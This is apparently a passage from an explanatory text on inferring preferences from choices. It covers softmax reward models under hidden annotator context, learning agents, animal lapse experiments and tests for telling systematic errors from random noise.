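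When there are more than two responses, the learned order of two of them can depend on which others are in the data. If every pair is compared equally often, softmax ranks responses by total wins, as Borda's rule does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this remains true under hidden context. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. If the data include only A and B, A comes first. Adding C, which everyone considers worse than B, puts B first, because B then wins 72.5% of its comparisons and A wins only 55%. This dependence also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

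One remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that a wide distribution can reveal disagreement. When tested on data that combined judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, without labels to distinguish them, the method detected the conflict between the two. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

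### Agents that are still learning

Some errors are systematic only for a while. Suppose a film viewer at first expects to like documentaries more than thrillers by a gap of 1, but after 50 choices discovers that thrillers are better by a gap of 2. A softmax fit that assumes constant utilities gives these results:

| Choices recorded | Share of thrillers | Estimated gap (true value 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
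| 100 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 500 | 82.0% | 1.51 |
| 5,000 | 87.5% | 1.94 |

More data help here because the viewer stops making the mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) find that how much an observer can infer in such cases depends on how the agent learns.

Suppose an observer knows only that an agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can do almost as well as the agent by assuming that the agent's latest action is the best one. But no method can reliably recover the rest of the agent's preferences. For example, an agent that always takes the same action might value only that action, or it might value all the actions equally.

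The other agent chooses by softmax, using estimated rewards that approach the true ones, so its mistakes keep revealing how it values the lesser options. The observer can work out which rewards would produce the frequencies of all its choices so far under softmax. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks towards zero if the agent learns fast enough and keeps taking every action often enough.

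These results are theorems, and the softmax result assumes that the observer knows β and that the agent never trembles. If the agent did tremble, the observer would infer gaps that are too small from the observed frequencies, even after the agent had finished learning. An observer with a long record could avoid some of the early bias by fitting only the later choices, but the sample would be smaller.

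### Signs of a systematic error

The observer first needs a reason to call a choice an error. Another option may dominate the chosen one, or the agent may have stated a different goal. The observer can then look for three signs that the error is systematic.

One sign of systematic errors is that they cluster on one option or in one kind of situation. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors on easy choices between a left-hand and a right-hand option, and takes the left-hand one in 17 of them. If the better option was equally often on each side, uniform trembles would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.3% of the time.

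Clustering can also show that apparent slips depend on value. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow, and went to the right or left for water. Their total lapse rate, which corresponds to ε, averaged 0.21 for clicks, 0.17 for flashes and 0.06 when both gave the same information. The rats also lapsed more when both signals were present but the flashes were uninformative than when the two signals matched. Both kinds of trial should have been equally noticeable, so greater attention to two signals seems unlikely to explain the lower lapse rate on matched trials.

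The experimenters then changed the amount of water on the right. A larger reward reduced errors on the fastest stimuli, for which right was correct, and a smaller reward increased them. Neither change affected errors on the slowest stimuli. Uniform trembles predict no change for either type of stimulus, and inattention predicts a change for both. Only three rats took part in each of these tests, but five others produced a similar pattern when wrong answers to fast stimuli sometimes earned water. When a light showed the rats where to go, they chose correctly about 99% of the time, so they had little trouble carrying out their choices.

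According to the paper, the rats were exploring because they weren't sure what each action would earn. Its model is a softmax with a β that falls as uncertainty rises. Because the reward for a correct answer is limited, the gap in value between the actions is finite even for the clearest stimulus, so some errors remain, and they look like trembles. An observer who estimated ε from easy stimuli would therefore discard choices that contain information about value. Varying the reward as well as the difficulty guards against this.

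*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* supports exploration over fatigue or disengagement as the explanation for lapses, because monkeys learned more from rewards in sessions with higher lapse rates (a correlation of 0.44 over 147 sessions). *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* proposes another source, that earlier trials bias how an animal weighs new evidence, and looks for the predicted pattern in the choices of 152 rats. An observer can check for such a bias by comparing errors after different outcomes on the previous trial.

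The second sign of a systematic error is that it recurs when the observer repeats the question. If an agent answers 50 equally clear questions twice, with an independent 10% chance of error on each answer, it should get an average of 0.5 questions wrong both times. If it gets the same five wrong both times, the cause is probably a stable belief, bias or preference. When annotators repeat their own answers consistently but disagree with one another, the disagreement is more likely to come from hidden context than from noise.

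Finally, the observer can supply information and see whether the error disappears. If the shopper switches to the plain peanuts once someone puts the two packs side by side, she probably hadn't noticed them before. If she keeps buying the flashy pack, the observer has better evidence that she likes it. Trembles should continue at the same rate either way.

Alice already knows about both the café and the doughnuts, so more information won't help her. The observer could instead ask her to order lunch a day ahead. If she then usually chooses the café, the delay has reversed her majority choice. Neither softmax noise nor trembles can do that while her utilities stay the same. The observer still has to decide which choice reflects what she wants. Evans and colleagues use the utilities before discounting, which favours the café, but that is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann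 describe, and Alice's choices alone can't confirm it.
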